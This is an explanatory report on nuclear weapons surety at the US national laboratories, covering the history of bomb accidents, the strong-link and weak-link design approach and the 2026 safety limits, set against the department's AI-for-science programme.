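# Nuclear weapons surety and the AI-for-science mandate at the US national laboratories

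## What the national laboratories do and what surety means

The US Department of Energy is responsible for federal energy research, cleaning up old nuclear sites, and designing and maintaining the country's nuclear warheads. Much of this work happens at 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear weapons. Over the decades, their engineers have developed a discipline they call surety, which aims to keep weapons from going off by accident or falling into the wrong hands. Since November 2025, the national laboratories have also led the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with artificial intelligence (AI).

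A surety engineer succeeds when nothing goes wrong for forty years, while a manager in the Genesis Mission succeeds when a result arrives sooner than expected. Both may work at the same laboratory, so an outside researcher who brings an AI model there cannot tell from the laboratory's name whether the work will be judged by the first standard or the second.

### Who owns, funds and runs the laboratories

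The federal government owns the 17 national laboratories but runs only the National Energy Technology Laboratory itself; contractors run the other 16. This arrangement dates from the years after the Second World War. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024), the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material without losing the academic scientists and industrial firms that had helped to make the bomb. It settled on a flexible agreement, now known as a management and operating contract, under which the government pays for the work and a university, company or consortium employs the people. In 2024 the department had about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees, counting the weapons plants and clean-up sites as well as the laboratories.

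Contractors vary widely. NLDC (2020), the council of the laboratories' directors, listed Princeton University as the operator of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and the Battelle Memorial Institute as the operator of Pacific Northwest. A federal site office oversees the contractor. At Ames in Iowa, for example, Iowa State University holds the contract and the Ames Site Office is responsible for the site (*At a Glance*, 2025).

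This division matters for safety because the department governs much of its work through internal directives, called DOE orders, which bind a contractor only once the department has written them into the contract. When the department replaced its main surety order in August 2026, it noted that cancelling the old edition did not release any contractor from its requirements, which stay in force until the contract is changed. Two sites can therefore work to different editions of the same order.

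The 16 contractor-run laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a study for Congress, counted 41 across the government. The status can give a laboratory access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not get. In return, the laboratory must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its activities fully to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Contracts run for up to five years at a time, but the agency can renew them, and Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest has operated under the same one since 1964. The duty of independence is relevant wherever a laboratory tests a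 company's AI model and also depends on that company's products.

The department splits responsibility for the laboratories among several offices. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that began work in 2000, oversees the three weapons laboratories. Its head is also the department's Under Secretary for Nuclear Security. The Office of Science oversees ten others and does most of the department's basic research. In recent years, the remaining four have answered to offices for nuclear power, other energy technologies and environmental clean-up. A different Under Secretary, Darío Gil, directs the Genesis Mission, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). A weapons laboratory that takes part in the mission therefore has a second Under Secretary overseeing that work.

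Congress supplies most of the money. For fiscal year 2024 it appropriated $8.24 billion for the department's science programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024), while NNSA's weapons account received $19.1 billion, according to the Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). The comparison is rough, because the weapons account also pays for four production plants and the Nevada site where NNSA experiments with nuclear materials. Even so, weapons work receives more money than science, and for 2026 the administration asked for $24.9 billion for weapons, 29% more than Congress had provided for 2025.

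### Which laboratories work on weapons

Los Alamos and Livermore design the "physics package", the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. It contains a primary, in which high explosive surrounds a plutonium core or "pit", and a secondary, which may contain uranium and lithium. Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and integrates the weapon with the missile or aircraft that will carry it. Sandia does much of the work of preventing an accidental detonation because the switches and firing circuits are non-nuclear parts. The details below come from the Congressional Research Service.

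| Laboratory | Established | Weapons work | Contractor | Permanent staff, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos (New Mexico) | 1943 | Lead designer for the B61, W76 and W88; also makes plutonium pits | Triad National Security: Battelle, Texas A&M, University of California | 12,800 |
| Lawrence Livermore (California) | 1952 | Lead designer for the W80-4 and W87-1; assesses the B83 and others | Lawrence Livermore National Security: Bechtel, University of California and others | 8,600 |
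| Sandia (New Mexico and California) | 1949 | Non-nuclear components and integration for all current warhead programmes | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a Honeywell subsidiary | 14,200 |

The same study lists nine of the other 14 laboratories as doing some work for the weapons programme: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Savannah River and SLAC. The list reflects a recent budget document, and at least two of the five laboratories missing from it have earlier links to nuclear weapons. Scientists at Ames produced uranium metal for the Manhattan Project before the laboratory formally existed, and the Princeton laboratory grew out of a project that had a hydrogen-bomb branch in the early 1950s.

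That leaves three laboratories that plausibly never had a weapons role. Two are accelerator centres for particle and nuclear physics, Fermilab in Illinois and the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia. The third began in the 1970s as a solar energy institute in Colorado and was long called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The Department of Energy renamed it the National Laboratory of the Rockies on 1 December 2025 (*Energy Department Renames NREL “National Lab of the Rockies”*, 2025).

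### The three parts of surety

The Department of Energy's governing order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (5 August 2026), defines surety as the safety, security and use control of nuclear explosives and nuclear weapons.

Safety means preventing an unintended nuclear detonation or the scattering of radioactive material as fine airborne particles. Security means keeping people from reaching, damaging, misusing or stealing the weapon. Use control covers the devices and procedures that allow prompt use when properly authorised and block or delay an unauthorised detonation. Intent separates safety from use control. If a technician connects the wrong cable to a warhead because he misread the procedure, the event is a safety matter. If he was trying to set the weapon off, it is a use control matter. In either case, security had already failed if he was not allowed in the room.

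Engineers sum up the aim of surety in the always/never requirement, under which a weapon must always work when the President authorises its use and never detonate otherwise. A companion order from the Department of Energy, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), also requires officials to guard against "denial of authorized use", meaning an act that would stop a weapon from working when the proper authority wants it to work. Surety is meant to make weapons dependable, so anyone who takes it for a general preference for caution will misunderstand the people who practise it.

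Safety is also distinct from reliability, which is the probability that a weapon performs as designed. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, explains that safety concerns how a weapon fails. A warhead in a burning aircraft need not work afterwards, but it must not explode, even if nobody is there to intervene. Designers therefore rely mostly on passive features.

The Department of Energy turns this into a fairly exact standard for work on nuclear explosives. Engineers start from each credible chain of events that could end in an unintended detonation or a violent reaction of the main high explosive. Each chain needs two independent positive measures, which are design features or procedures that interrupt it, so that the second works if the first fails. Two measures that depend on each other count as one. The department also ranks the measures. Engineers should first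 remove the hazard. If they can't, they should add an engineered barrier, preferably a passive one, and rely on written procedures only where engineering cannot control the hazard. For example, with a piece of electrical test equipment, the first choice would be to keep it out of the room, the second would be a plug that cannot fit the weapon, and the last would be an instruction not to connect it.

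The order qualifies the rule in two ways. The department concedes that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee. It also allows an operation to go ahead without the second independent measure if other means make it adequately safe. In that case the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, who is well above the people with a schedule to keep, has to approve the work, not just the line manager who normally authorises it.

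The Energy Department shares this work with the Defense Department. The armed forces hold a weapon for most of its life, while NNSA designs, builds, transports and dismantles it. Under a 1983 memorandum, each department judges surety independently.

### What surety does not cover

The surety order applies to contracts for carrying out, managing, overseeing or directly supporting operations on nuclear explosives. It does not cover most of a national laboratory's work, and the other dangers there have their own rules and specialists.

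Nuclear facility safety concerns buildings such as reactors and plutonium workshops, and above all the release of radioactive material from them. It normally covers an accidental chain reaction in fissile material on a workbench. The Department of Energy's surety order excludes that kind of criticality safety unless the work could affect a nuclear explosive nearby. Worker safety deals with falls, electric shocks, lasers and toxic dust; the department's main regulation on it, 10 CFR Part 851, dates from 2006. Information security protects secrets and the computers that hold them.

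A laboratory can be strict in one of these fields and lax in another. Its warhead designs may meet every surety standard while a nearby plutonium workshop has poor criticality controls or staff lose track of classified files. Praise for "the laboratories' safety record" means little unless the reader knows which field it covers. The rules are also changing. On 13 August 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced updated operating directives for its laboratories, plants and sites, with the stated aim of giving staff more time for their missions.

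AI safety is the newest and least settled of these fields. It is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether the cause is misuse, error or a system acting on aims its developers did not intend. It overlaps with surety in one area, "digital assurance", which requires weapons engineers to protect software and electronics against tampering, both in the weapon and in the tools used to design, produce and test it. On a plain reading, that requirement would cover an AI model that helped to design a warhead but not one that searched for better battery materials, even if both ran in the same building.

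### Safety culture

Safety specialists use the term "safety culture" for what written rules do not show, such as how people behave when a deadline is close and no inspector is present. The Energy Department defines it as the values and behaviour that leaders model and staff adopt as their own, and that make safe work the overriding priority. The term spread after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to describe failings that equipment faults could not explain.

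Nobody can measure it directly, so assessors use anonymous questionnaires, confidential interviews and group discussions, and they sit in on meetings and watch people work. They also check records to see how many problems staff report, how long known defects wait for repair, and how often managers grant exceptions. Any of these sources can mislead. A small number of reported problems may mean that there are few problems or that people are afraid to report them, and staff who expect their manager to read their questionnaire will answer with that in mind. Assessors therefore compare the sources. If managers describe an open workplace but technicians privately describe a fearful one, assessors treat the disagreement as a finding.

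Safety culture also belongs to groups rather than to institutions. If the people who handle explosives at a laboratory have an excellent safety culture, that is only weak evidence that a new computing group at the same site, staffed from the software industry, has one too.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, with few hand-written rules for particular tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026.

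An AI agent is a system in which a model works towards a goal over many steps and uses tools to take actions, such as running code, searching a database or sending commands to an instrument. This makes its mistakes a different safety concern from a chatbot's, because an agent can act on an error before anyone has the chance to catch it in the text.

A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. Others measure how it tends to behave without exact instructions, or how well its safeguards hold against a determined user. A low score on a dangerous skill is limited evidence that the model lacks that skill, because testers with more time or better tools might have obtained a higher score.

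AI for science is the use of models, agents and automated instruments to do or speed up research. The Department of Energy describes its version as a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. AI for science is different from AI safety, because a system can be excellent at chemistry and still propose a dangerous synthesis.

The Department of Energy used the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" in two announcements in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026), and the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) on the Genesis Mission uses it as a topic label. The term may confuse newcomers because the department seems to mean roughly what it used to call AI, while AI safety researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

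### Five tests of which role prevails

The useful evidence of how a laboratory weighs safety against speed comes from cases where the two conflict, since its leaders will say they value both and may well mean it. Five questions help identify these cases. If the answers support different conclusions, what people did in a real conflict should count for more than a budget or a written rule.

1. What gives way when schedule and safety conflict? A declaration that safety comes first is no evidence, because every organisation makes one. A postponed launch is evidence, and so is a skipped review, especially if one can find out who agreed to skip it.
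2. Who can stop work? Contractors who handle nuclear explosives have both the authority and the duty to disallow an operation that they judge unsafe, under the Department of Energy's surety order. In an AI project one would look for a person with the same power, ask whether that person's pay and promotion depend on the project, and check whether anyone has ever used the power.
3. Where do money and staff go? Totals say little, since safety spending often sits inside project budgets and a large programme may be a careful one. Changes say more: whether the number of safety specialists keeps up with the work, and what managers cut first in a lean year.
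4. Who may see and publish results? Some secrecy is right, as with weapon designs or recipes for pathogens, so the mere existence of secrets settles nothing. It matters more who decides, whether a company can block a finding that embarrasses it, and whether anyone outside the project reads the full version.
5. What happens to people who object? One would want to know whether they got an answer, whether the decision changed, and whether they kept their jobs and their access. This is the hardest of the five to observe, because people who saw what happened to the last objector and kept quiet leave no record.

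## Bomb accidents and the always/never requirement, 1945–1990

The first American atomic bombs could not cause a nuclear explosion in storage, because crews kept the fissile material in a removable capsule, away from the high explosive, and brought the two together only when they were about to use the bomb. A crash could still set off the explosive and kill people nearby, and crashes were frequent. In February 1950, the crew of a failing B-36 dropped its bomb into the Pacific and bailed out. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver counts four similar accidents later that year. None of these accidents could have produced a nuclear yield.

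*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by an engineer who joined Sandia in 1957, calls this protection absolute unless someone meant to set the bomb off. Even then, that person would have needed the capsule, which stayed with a civilian custodian from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a predecessor of the Energy Department.

### Why sealed weapons were more dangerous

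Assembling a bomb before use was slow. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that crews no longer had time to do it once the Cold War intensified and planners began to fear a surprise attack. In 1957 the stockpile began to include "sealed-pit" weapons, in which the factory permanently enclosed the fissile material inside the high explosive. These weapons used less fissile material and, according to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), needed much less maintenance.

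Sandia changed the power supply at about the same time. The old batteries needed charging and lasted less than a month once installed. The new ones stayed inert inside the weapon for years until an electrical pulse activated them. A stored bomb now contained everything it needed for a nuclear explosion, and its safety depended on a few switches between the batteries and the detonators.

Meanwhile, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, was keeping its weapons readier for use. Before the sealed designs arrived, it had already put some bombers on ground alert, fuelled and loaded, with the capsules in a motor-driven mechanism that could push them into the bombs. Nobody told the AEC, which, Stevens writes, found out only when the heat of the capsules began to cause reliability problems. Later the command kept armed B-52s in the air around the clock, so any crash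 could involve a complete weapon.

Some officials saw the danger early. In 1957 Donald Quarles, a former president of Sandia who had become Secretary of the Air Force, prompted the creation of a safety board under Navy Captain William Klee. The board examined 14 sealed-pit projects and made 18 recommendations, some of which called for fundamental changes to Sandia's designs. People at Sandia accused the board of "nit-picking" and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory nevertheless spent a year preparing its response with the other two weapons laboratories.

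### The accidents that changed minds

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One hit the ground at speed and broke apart. The other came down under its parachute almost undamaged, roughly as it would have in an attack. Parker Jones, who supervised weapon system safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a secret 1969 memo, which Weaver quotes. The break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a "ready/safe" switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to safe. Jones concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

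The bomb's dependence on that switch went back to an argument at Sandia in 1955. Don Cotter, who led one bomb project, wanted one such switch in the low-voltage circuit and another in the high-voltage circuit. Lee Hollingsworth, who led two others, thought the low-voltage switch was enough. Neither had authority over the other, so both designs went into the stockpile. The Mark 39, the type of bomb in the Goldsboro crash, was one of Hollingsworth's projects. Stevens adds that a Sandia repair kit for this type was already in the supply pipeline when the aircraft crashed, and that bombs of this type then stayed off alert until crews had fitted the kit.

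The surviving switch was not especially trustworthy either. In many bombs a small motor turned it when it received 28 volts, the same voltage that ran through the aircraft's wiring, so a short circuit could turn the switch without any action by the crew. In the slides for his 2011 paper, Donnell counts 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 through equipment malfunction or human error. A bomb needed further signals before it could fire, so this does not mean there were 25 near-detonations. The count also can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many switches were in service. But it is high enough to rule out treating the switch as a near-perfect last barrier.

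In 1962, crews at an overseas base unloaded a package of four Mark 28 bombs from an alert aircraft and found the high-voltage switches in all four set to "armed". Paul Souder, an engineer in Stevens's division, took seven months to find the cause. A loose nut in an Air Force junction box had connected an obsolete radar-heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the cockpit control. The Defense Department did not classify the event as an accident, so no response team had to investigate it.

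On 8 December 1964, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons was turning onto an icy runway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana when jet blast from the aircraft ahead helped push it off the taxiway. It struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire. Parts of all five weapons burned, though the contamination stayed close to the wreck. There was no nuclear yield, but designers could not fully explain why. They had assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Plummer and Greenwood say that some of these assumptions had no technical basis and were badly misleading. Donnell ranks Bunker Hill with Goldsboro among the most significant accidents of the decade. That seems to be a later judgment, because Stevens recalls no particular concern among Sandia's weapon developers at the time.

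The United States could not keep the next two accidents secret. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain, and its four bombs fell. One landed intact, and searchers took until April to recover another from the sea. The high explosive in the other two went off on impact and scattered plutonium, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. The shape of the warheads probably prevented a nuclear explosion. An impact normally sets off the explosive at a single point, which squeezes the pit unevenly and, in a sound design, produces almost no chain reaction. Engineers call such a weapon "one-point safe", but some early sealed-pit designs were not.

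On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed about seven miles from the runway at Thule in Greenland. The journalist Eric Schlosser, in *Command and Control* (2013), traces the crash to foam cushions that caught fire after a crewman stowed them over a heating vent. The fire after the crash destroyed all four bombs without a nuclear yield, and workers removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The military ended the airborne alert the day after the crash. Ending the flights was the surest way to prevent contamination like that at Palomares and Thule, which better switches would not have prevented.

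### Why "always" and "never" conflict

Engineers faced the always/never problem decades before the political scientist Peter Feaver discussed it in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The "always" requirement came first. In the 1940s there was only enough fissile material for a handful of bombs, so Los Alamos wanted fewer than one dud in 50,000 uses. Its designers had to work with ordinary parts, including spring-driven timers from kitchen ovens, and duplicated them to compensate for failures.

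Duplicating a switch helps "always" or "never", depending on how the two switches are wired. A single switch might fail to close on one proper command in 1,000 and close wrongly in one accident in 1,000. If two such switches are wired in series, current has to pass through both, so an accident has to close both. If they fail independently, the risk of that falls to one in a million, but the chance of a dud roughly doubles, to two in 1,000, because either switch can block a proper command. Wiring them in parallel does the reverse, cutting duds to one in a million and roughly doubling accidental closures. A designer can use better switches or combine the two layouts, but every extra safety switch in the firing path is one more part that can make an authorised launch fail.

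The armed services mostly pressed for "always". In 1958 an Air Force safety group noted that anyone who knew the circuits of a new missile warhead could detonate it with a few pieces of equipment and a little time. The group proposed relying on guards. Bob Peurifoy, a young section supervisor at Sandia, wanted a safeguard in the weapon itself and had his team add a switch that would close only when it sensed the motion of flight. Sandia promised the Air Force conversion kits by August 1959. The Army, which was adapting the same warhead for its Jupiter missile, objected that the switch might interfere with arming as the warhead re-entered the atmosphere, so Sandia redesigned the switch to work during launch instead. Stevens, who worked on the switch, writes that the Army never accepted the need for it.

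The Air Force also promoted safety. It set up the country's first dedicated nuclear safety organisation in 1957, and an Air Force group endorsed Peurifoy's switch. Sandia also had deadlines to meet. When the engineer Del Olson reported in 1954 that the high-voltage safety switch was not ready, the vice president for development, Robert Poole, told him that a delay was unacceptable, which in effect meant accepting a less safe switch if necessary. Olson's team fixed the fault in time. Stevens also says that, to his knowledge, the AEC laboratories never missed a weapons delivery date.

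### How the 1968 criteria came about

Until 1968, nobody had settled how safe a nuclear weapon had to be. According to Weaver, an early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and so proposed an annual limit of one chance in 100,000 for an accidental hydrogen-bomb explosion and one in 125 for a smaller atomic bomb. By the late 1960s several such figures were in circulation, and officials could not tell whether each applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a lifetime. Some analysts also multiplied in the low probability of a crash, which made a weapon look safer even though the weapon itself had not changed.

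Carl Walske, the Defense Secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the numerical requirements in a letter of 14 March 1968. His main limit for abnormal environments, one in a million, applies once an accident has happened, such as an aircraft crash or a fire involving the bomb, so the Air Force could no longer meet the standard by promising fewer crashes. Donnell lists the demand for numerical requirements among the decisions that followed Palomares and Thule. Stevens dates the work on them to 1967–1968, so it seems to have begun before the Thule crash, though Walske sent his letter less than eight weeks after it.

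Sandia set up a weapon safety department around this time and soon found that it could not calculate whether existing weapons met the new limits. Too few weapons had been in accidents for the statistics to mean much, and nobody knew how the parts behaved when crushed or burned. The engineers began burning parts and filled a room with charred circuit boards, some of which had formed new electrical paths in the heat. They took managers and Pentagon visitors through it. Within two years they had a new approach to design, based on strong links and weak links, and good reason to doubt the safety of the bombs already on alert.

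### The long argument over the old weapons

Walske wrote his limits for the requirements documents that govern a weapon's design, so they did not make bombs already deployed any safer. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote to the AEC questioning the safety of the air-delivered weapons on quick-reaction alert. Their designers had expected them to spend most of their lives in storage, with short periods of transport, but the weapons now spent long periods on fuelled aircraft. Fowler wanted the government to refit them or restrict their use. Sandia tried again with a "stockpile initiative" in 1977, and its staff spent much of the early 1980s giving briefings and testimony on a programme of improvements. Weaver writes that changes the engineers considered urgent routinely waited years, and sometimes decades, for military approval and money from Congress.

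The services argued that no weapon had ever gone off by accident, that a refit cost money that could go towards a replacement, and that a bomb in the workshop was not on alert. The laboratories' own principles may also have made it harder to argue for refits. Stevens lists among Sandia's working principles that a design should earn no credit for being "safer" than an agreed threshold. This discourages endless spending on small improvements, but it also makes it awkward to argue for rebuilding a weapon that passed under an older standard.

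Even a weapon with the new hardware could lose part of its protection in service. The F-4 fighters that carried the B61-5 bomb for NATO were too old to send the coded signal in flight that the bomb's new safety switch required. Stevens proposed that the loading crew send the signal on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert with one of the two safety features disabled.

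In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear-armed short-range attack missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and according to Schlosser, the wind kept the flames away from them. Four days later a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, after a repairman dropped a wrench socket that punctured a fuel tank. The explosion killed one person, but the warhead remained intact. The short-range missiles stayed on alert until June 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered them off the bombers after the directors of the weapons laboratories had warned Congress about them. That December a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee that little more than half of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system.

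### Persistence or delay

One can read this history as a success for stubborn insiders. Peurifoy, who later became a Sandia vice president, spent much of his career on the problem. Souder looked for the loose nut although no rule required him to. When Sandia found in 1962 that stray radio energy might operate a safety device in the B27 bomb, it had the bombs taken out of service at once and redesigned the circuit. Stevens says good safety work requires committed managers, some independence for the assessors and, most importantly, deep technical knowledge.

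The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he compares two theories. The first holds that an organisation can run a dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are rare but unavoidable where parts interact in unforeseen ways and a fault can spread before anyone stops it. Sagan found that the second theory explained the history of American nuclear weapons better. In one of his cases, the B-52 that crashed at Thule had been circling the base as a backup, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the base's radar from a broken telephone line. If one of the plane's bombs had detonated over the base, the explosion would have looked like the attack the plane was there to check for.

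The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none with a nuclear yield, but this record is limited evidence of safety. Even treating the accidents as equal and independent trials, it is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of nuclear detonation as high as 9% per accident. Walske's limit was one in a million. The early accidents add little evidence because the capsule was stored elsewhere.

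Both readings fit part of the evidence, and the speed of repairs seems to have depended on who bore the burden. Sandia often acted within months when the fault was in its own hardware and it could absorb the cost. Repairs slowed when the armed services had to find the money or give up some readiness, and in those cases the insiders' persistence kept the issue under discussion but did not settle it. Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links that required a unique coded signal. Sandia had developed the first of these links about 25 years earlier, and its engineers were still looking for room to fit them.

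## How strong links and weak links keep a weapon safe

Sandia's engineers could not predict how hundreds of ordinary parts would behave in a burning aircraft, so they made a weapon's safety depend on a few parts they could design and check for that purpose. Their approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, has three principles. Isolation keeps energy away from the parts that a nuclear explosion needs. Incompatibility makes the signal that ends this isolation unlike anything an accident would produce. Inoperability makes the weapon useless before a severe accident can destroy the isolation. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) calls isolation the first among equals because the other two principles support it.

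Donnell calls the goal "assured safety", meaning that in any accident, either the isolation holds or the weapon permanently stops working before the isolation fails. Designers want this to hold even in accidents nobody foresaw, which is more ambitious than aiming for a low accident rate.

### The barrier and its gate

Designers put the parts that a nuclear explosion needs inside an "exclusion region" and surround it with a barrier, such as a steel enclosure. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless, because some energy has to get in to fire the detonators. The barrier therefore needs a gate, called a strong link. This rugged switch blocks energy from the exclusion region until it receives the correct signal, and it has to keep blocking through fire, shock and vibration up to a specified severity.

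Every barrier leaks a little, so designers also avoid signals that resemble ordinary electricity. Wolfgang's example of a bad choice is 440-volt, three-phase power, a common commercial supply. The old ready/safe switches had this weakness, since many ran on the aircraft's own 28 volts.

Solenoids or small motors supply the movement inside a strong link. A mechanism called the discriminator checks whether the movements follow the right pattern and, if they do, opens a path for the energy. In the first strong links, the energy passed through electrical contacts. Some later ones move pieces of ferrite, a magnetic material, between the two halves of a transformer, or rotate a small explosive pellet into line between the detonator and the main explosive. Sandia has kept these devices mechanical because its engineers can predict how mechanical parts will behave in an accident.

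The W76-1, a submarine-launched warhead, has three such safety components. According to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, the missile's acceleration first closes several circuits in a launch accelerometer. Each of two strong links, one electrical and one magnetic, must then receive its own signal before energy from the battery can reach the capacitor that stores it for the detonators. Workers assemble the electrical strong link by hand from 250 pieces. If any piece jams, the warhead could be a dud, so a device added for safety can also make the weapon less reliable.

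### A signal that accidents are unlikely to imitate

A falling bomb moves in much the same way whether the crew dropped it or the aircraft broke up, as at Goldsboro. Sensors that detect flight therefore cannot be used to tell whether anyone meant to use the weapon. Sandia addressed this problem with the "unique signal", a coded pattern that an accident is very unlikely to generate. Weapons typically have two strong links, each with a different pattern. In the first generation, one strong link responded to a signal of human intent and the other to a signal tied to the weapon's trajectory.

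*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares the signal to a maze with 24 steps. Each step is one of two events, A or B, such as a push or a pull on a cable, or two different electrical pulses. Steel teeth in the strong link represent the correct sequence. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, but a single wrong event locks it in the safe position, and nobody can reset the standard version remotely.

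Twenty-four choices between two events give about 16.8 million possible sequences. An accident would have one chance in 16.8 million of producing the right one only if damaged equipment generated the two events independently and with equal probability. If the right sequence were 23 As followed by one B, for example, a faulty circuit that produced A 23 times out of 24 would have about one chance in 64 of generating it. A sequence that alternated between A and B would be worse, since a live wire swinging between two contacts might produce it almost every time.

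Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend roughly equal numbers of As and Bs, and of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB. They also rule out runs of more than four identical events and any regular rhythm. For a balanced example sequence, their formula gives a worst-case probability of about one in 8 million. The formula assumes that each event in the accident depends at most on the one just before it. Since events in a real accident might also depend on earlier ones, they chose 24 steps partly by engineering judgment, with a margin for weaknesses that nobody had noticed.

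The unique signal also removes the need to prove that all the wiring and computers between the crew and the strong link would behave safely in a crash. This holds only if that equipment passes on one event at a time and never stores the sequence.

Engineers have broken this condition. One arrangement let the crew enter a 47-step signal with eight keystrokes, which downstream equipment expanded into the full sequence. This was convenient for the crew, but it meant the equipment held information about the correct sequence. The equipment also screened out most of the wrong sequences, which would otherwise have locked the strong link. Cooper warns in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* that improper use of the signals can create "a false sense of complacency".

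The sequence is usually unclassified because it is designed to guard against accidents. Use control covers the separate problem of stopping a person who knows the sequence.

### What happens in a fire

A strong link will eventually fail in a hot enough fire, so the weapon also has a weak link. This is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, designed to fail early and irreversibly in an accident. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the firing energy, built from materials with a low melting point. Because the capacitor fails when these materials melt, the weapon becomes safe without a sensor, a power supply or a human decision.

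Wolfgang describes a transport accident in which a power line falls on a warhead. He assumes the accident has already destroyed the warhead's ordinary safety switch. The two strong links still block the current, so the warhead is safe even though its weak link is intact.

If the vehicle's fuel then catches fire, the capacitor melts first, and the warhead can no longer fire its detonators. The strong links may fail later and let current into the exclusion region, but by then there is no working capacitor for it to charge. Wolfgang calls this the "thermal race", in which the weak link has to fail well before the strong links do.

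| Strong links | Weak link | Condition of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Intact | Safe, because energy cannot reach the detonation system |
| Blocking | Failed | Safe and permanently unusable |
| Failed | Failed earlier | Safe, because the detonation system no longer works |
| Failed | Still intact | Safety no longer assured |

The last row describes the same electrical state that a crew creates on purpose when it uses the weapon. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, call this state a loss of assured safety and note that the system will not necessarily operate. Even so, nobody can rule out a detonation any longer.

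Their paper shows how to calculate the chance that the strong link fails before the weak link. Individual parts vary, so each link has a range of possible failure temperatures. In a simple example with invented numbers, the weak link fails between 200°C and 600°C and the strong link between 500°C and 1,000°C, with every temperature in each range equally likely. Both start at 100°C. The weak link heats by 2°C a minute and the strong link by 2.1°C a minute. The strong link then fails first 3.7% of the time.

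Most of that risk comes from the overlap between 500°C and 600°C, where an unusually tough weak link can outlast an unusually fragile strong link. Without the small difference in heating between the two links, the same calculation would give 2.5%. Designers therefore try to put the links side by side, where they should experience the same fire. A strong link that never failed below 625°C would reduce the risk in this example to zero.

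For a real weapon, engineers know less about the fire and the parts than the example assumes. Sandia researchers have kept working on this problem. In *Margins associated with loss of assured safety*, Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry study how much time separates the two failures, since a weak link that fails seconds before the strong link gives less assurance than one that fails an hour before. In *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/Strong Link Systems*, Brooks, Darby and Helton apply a method that gives a range of probabilities where the evidence does not justify a single number.

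### The limits in the 2026 order

The Department of Energy sets out the current requirements in its surety order, DOE O 452.1G, which it approved on 5 August 2026. For new and refurbished weapon designs, the order contains three numerical limits:

- In normal environments, meaning the storage, handling and flight conditions that planners expect, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
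- In abnormal environments, the chance must not exceed one in a million for each credible accident or exposure.
- If the high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The weapon must meet this limit through its basic design, without a separate safing device.

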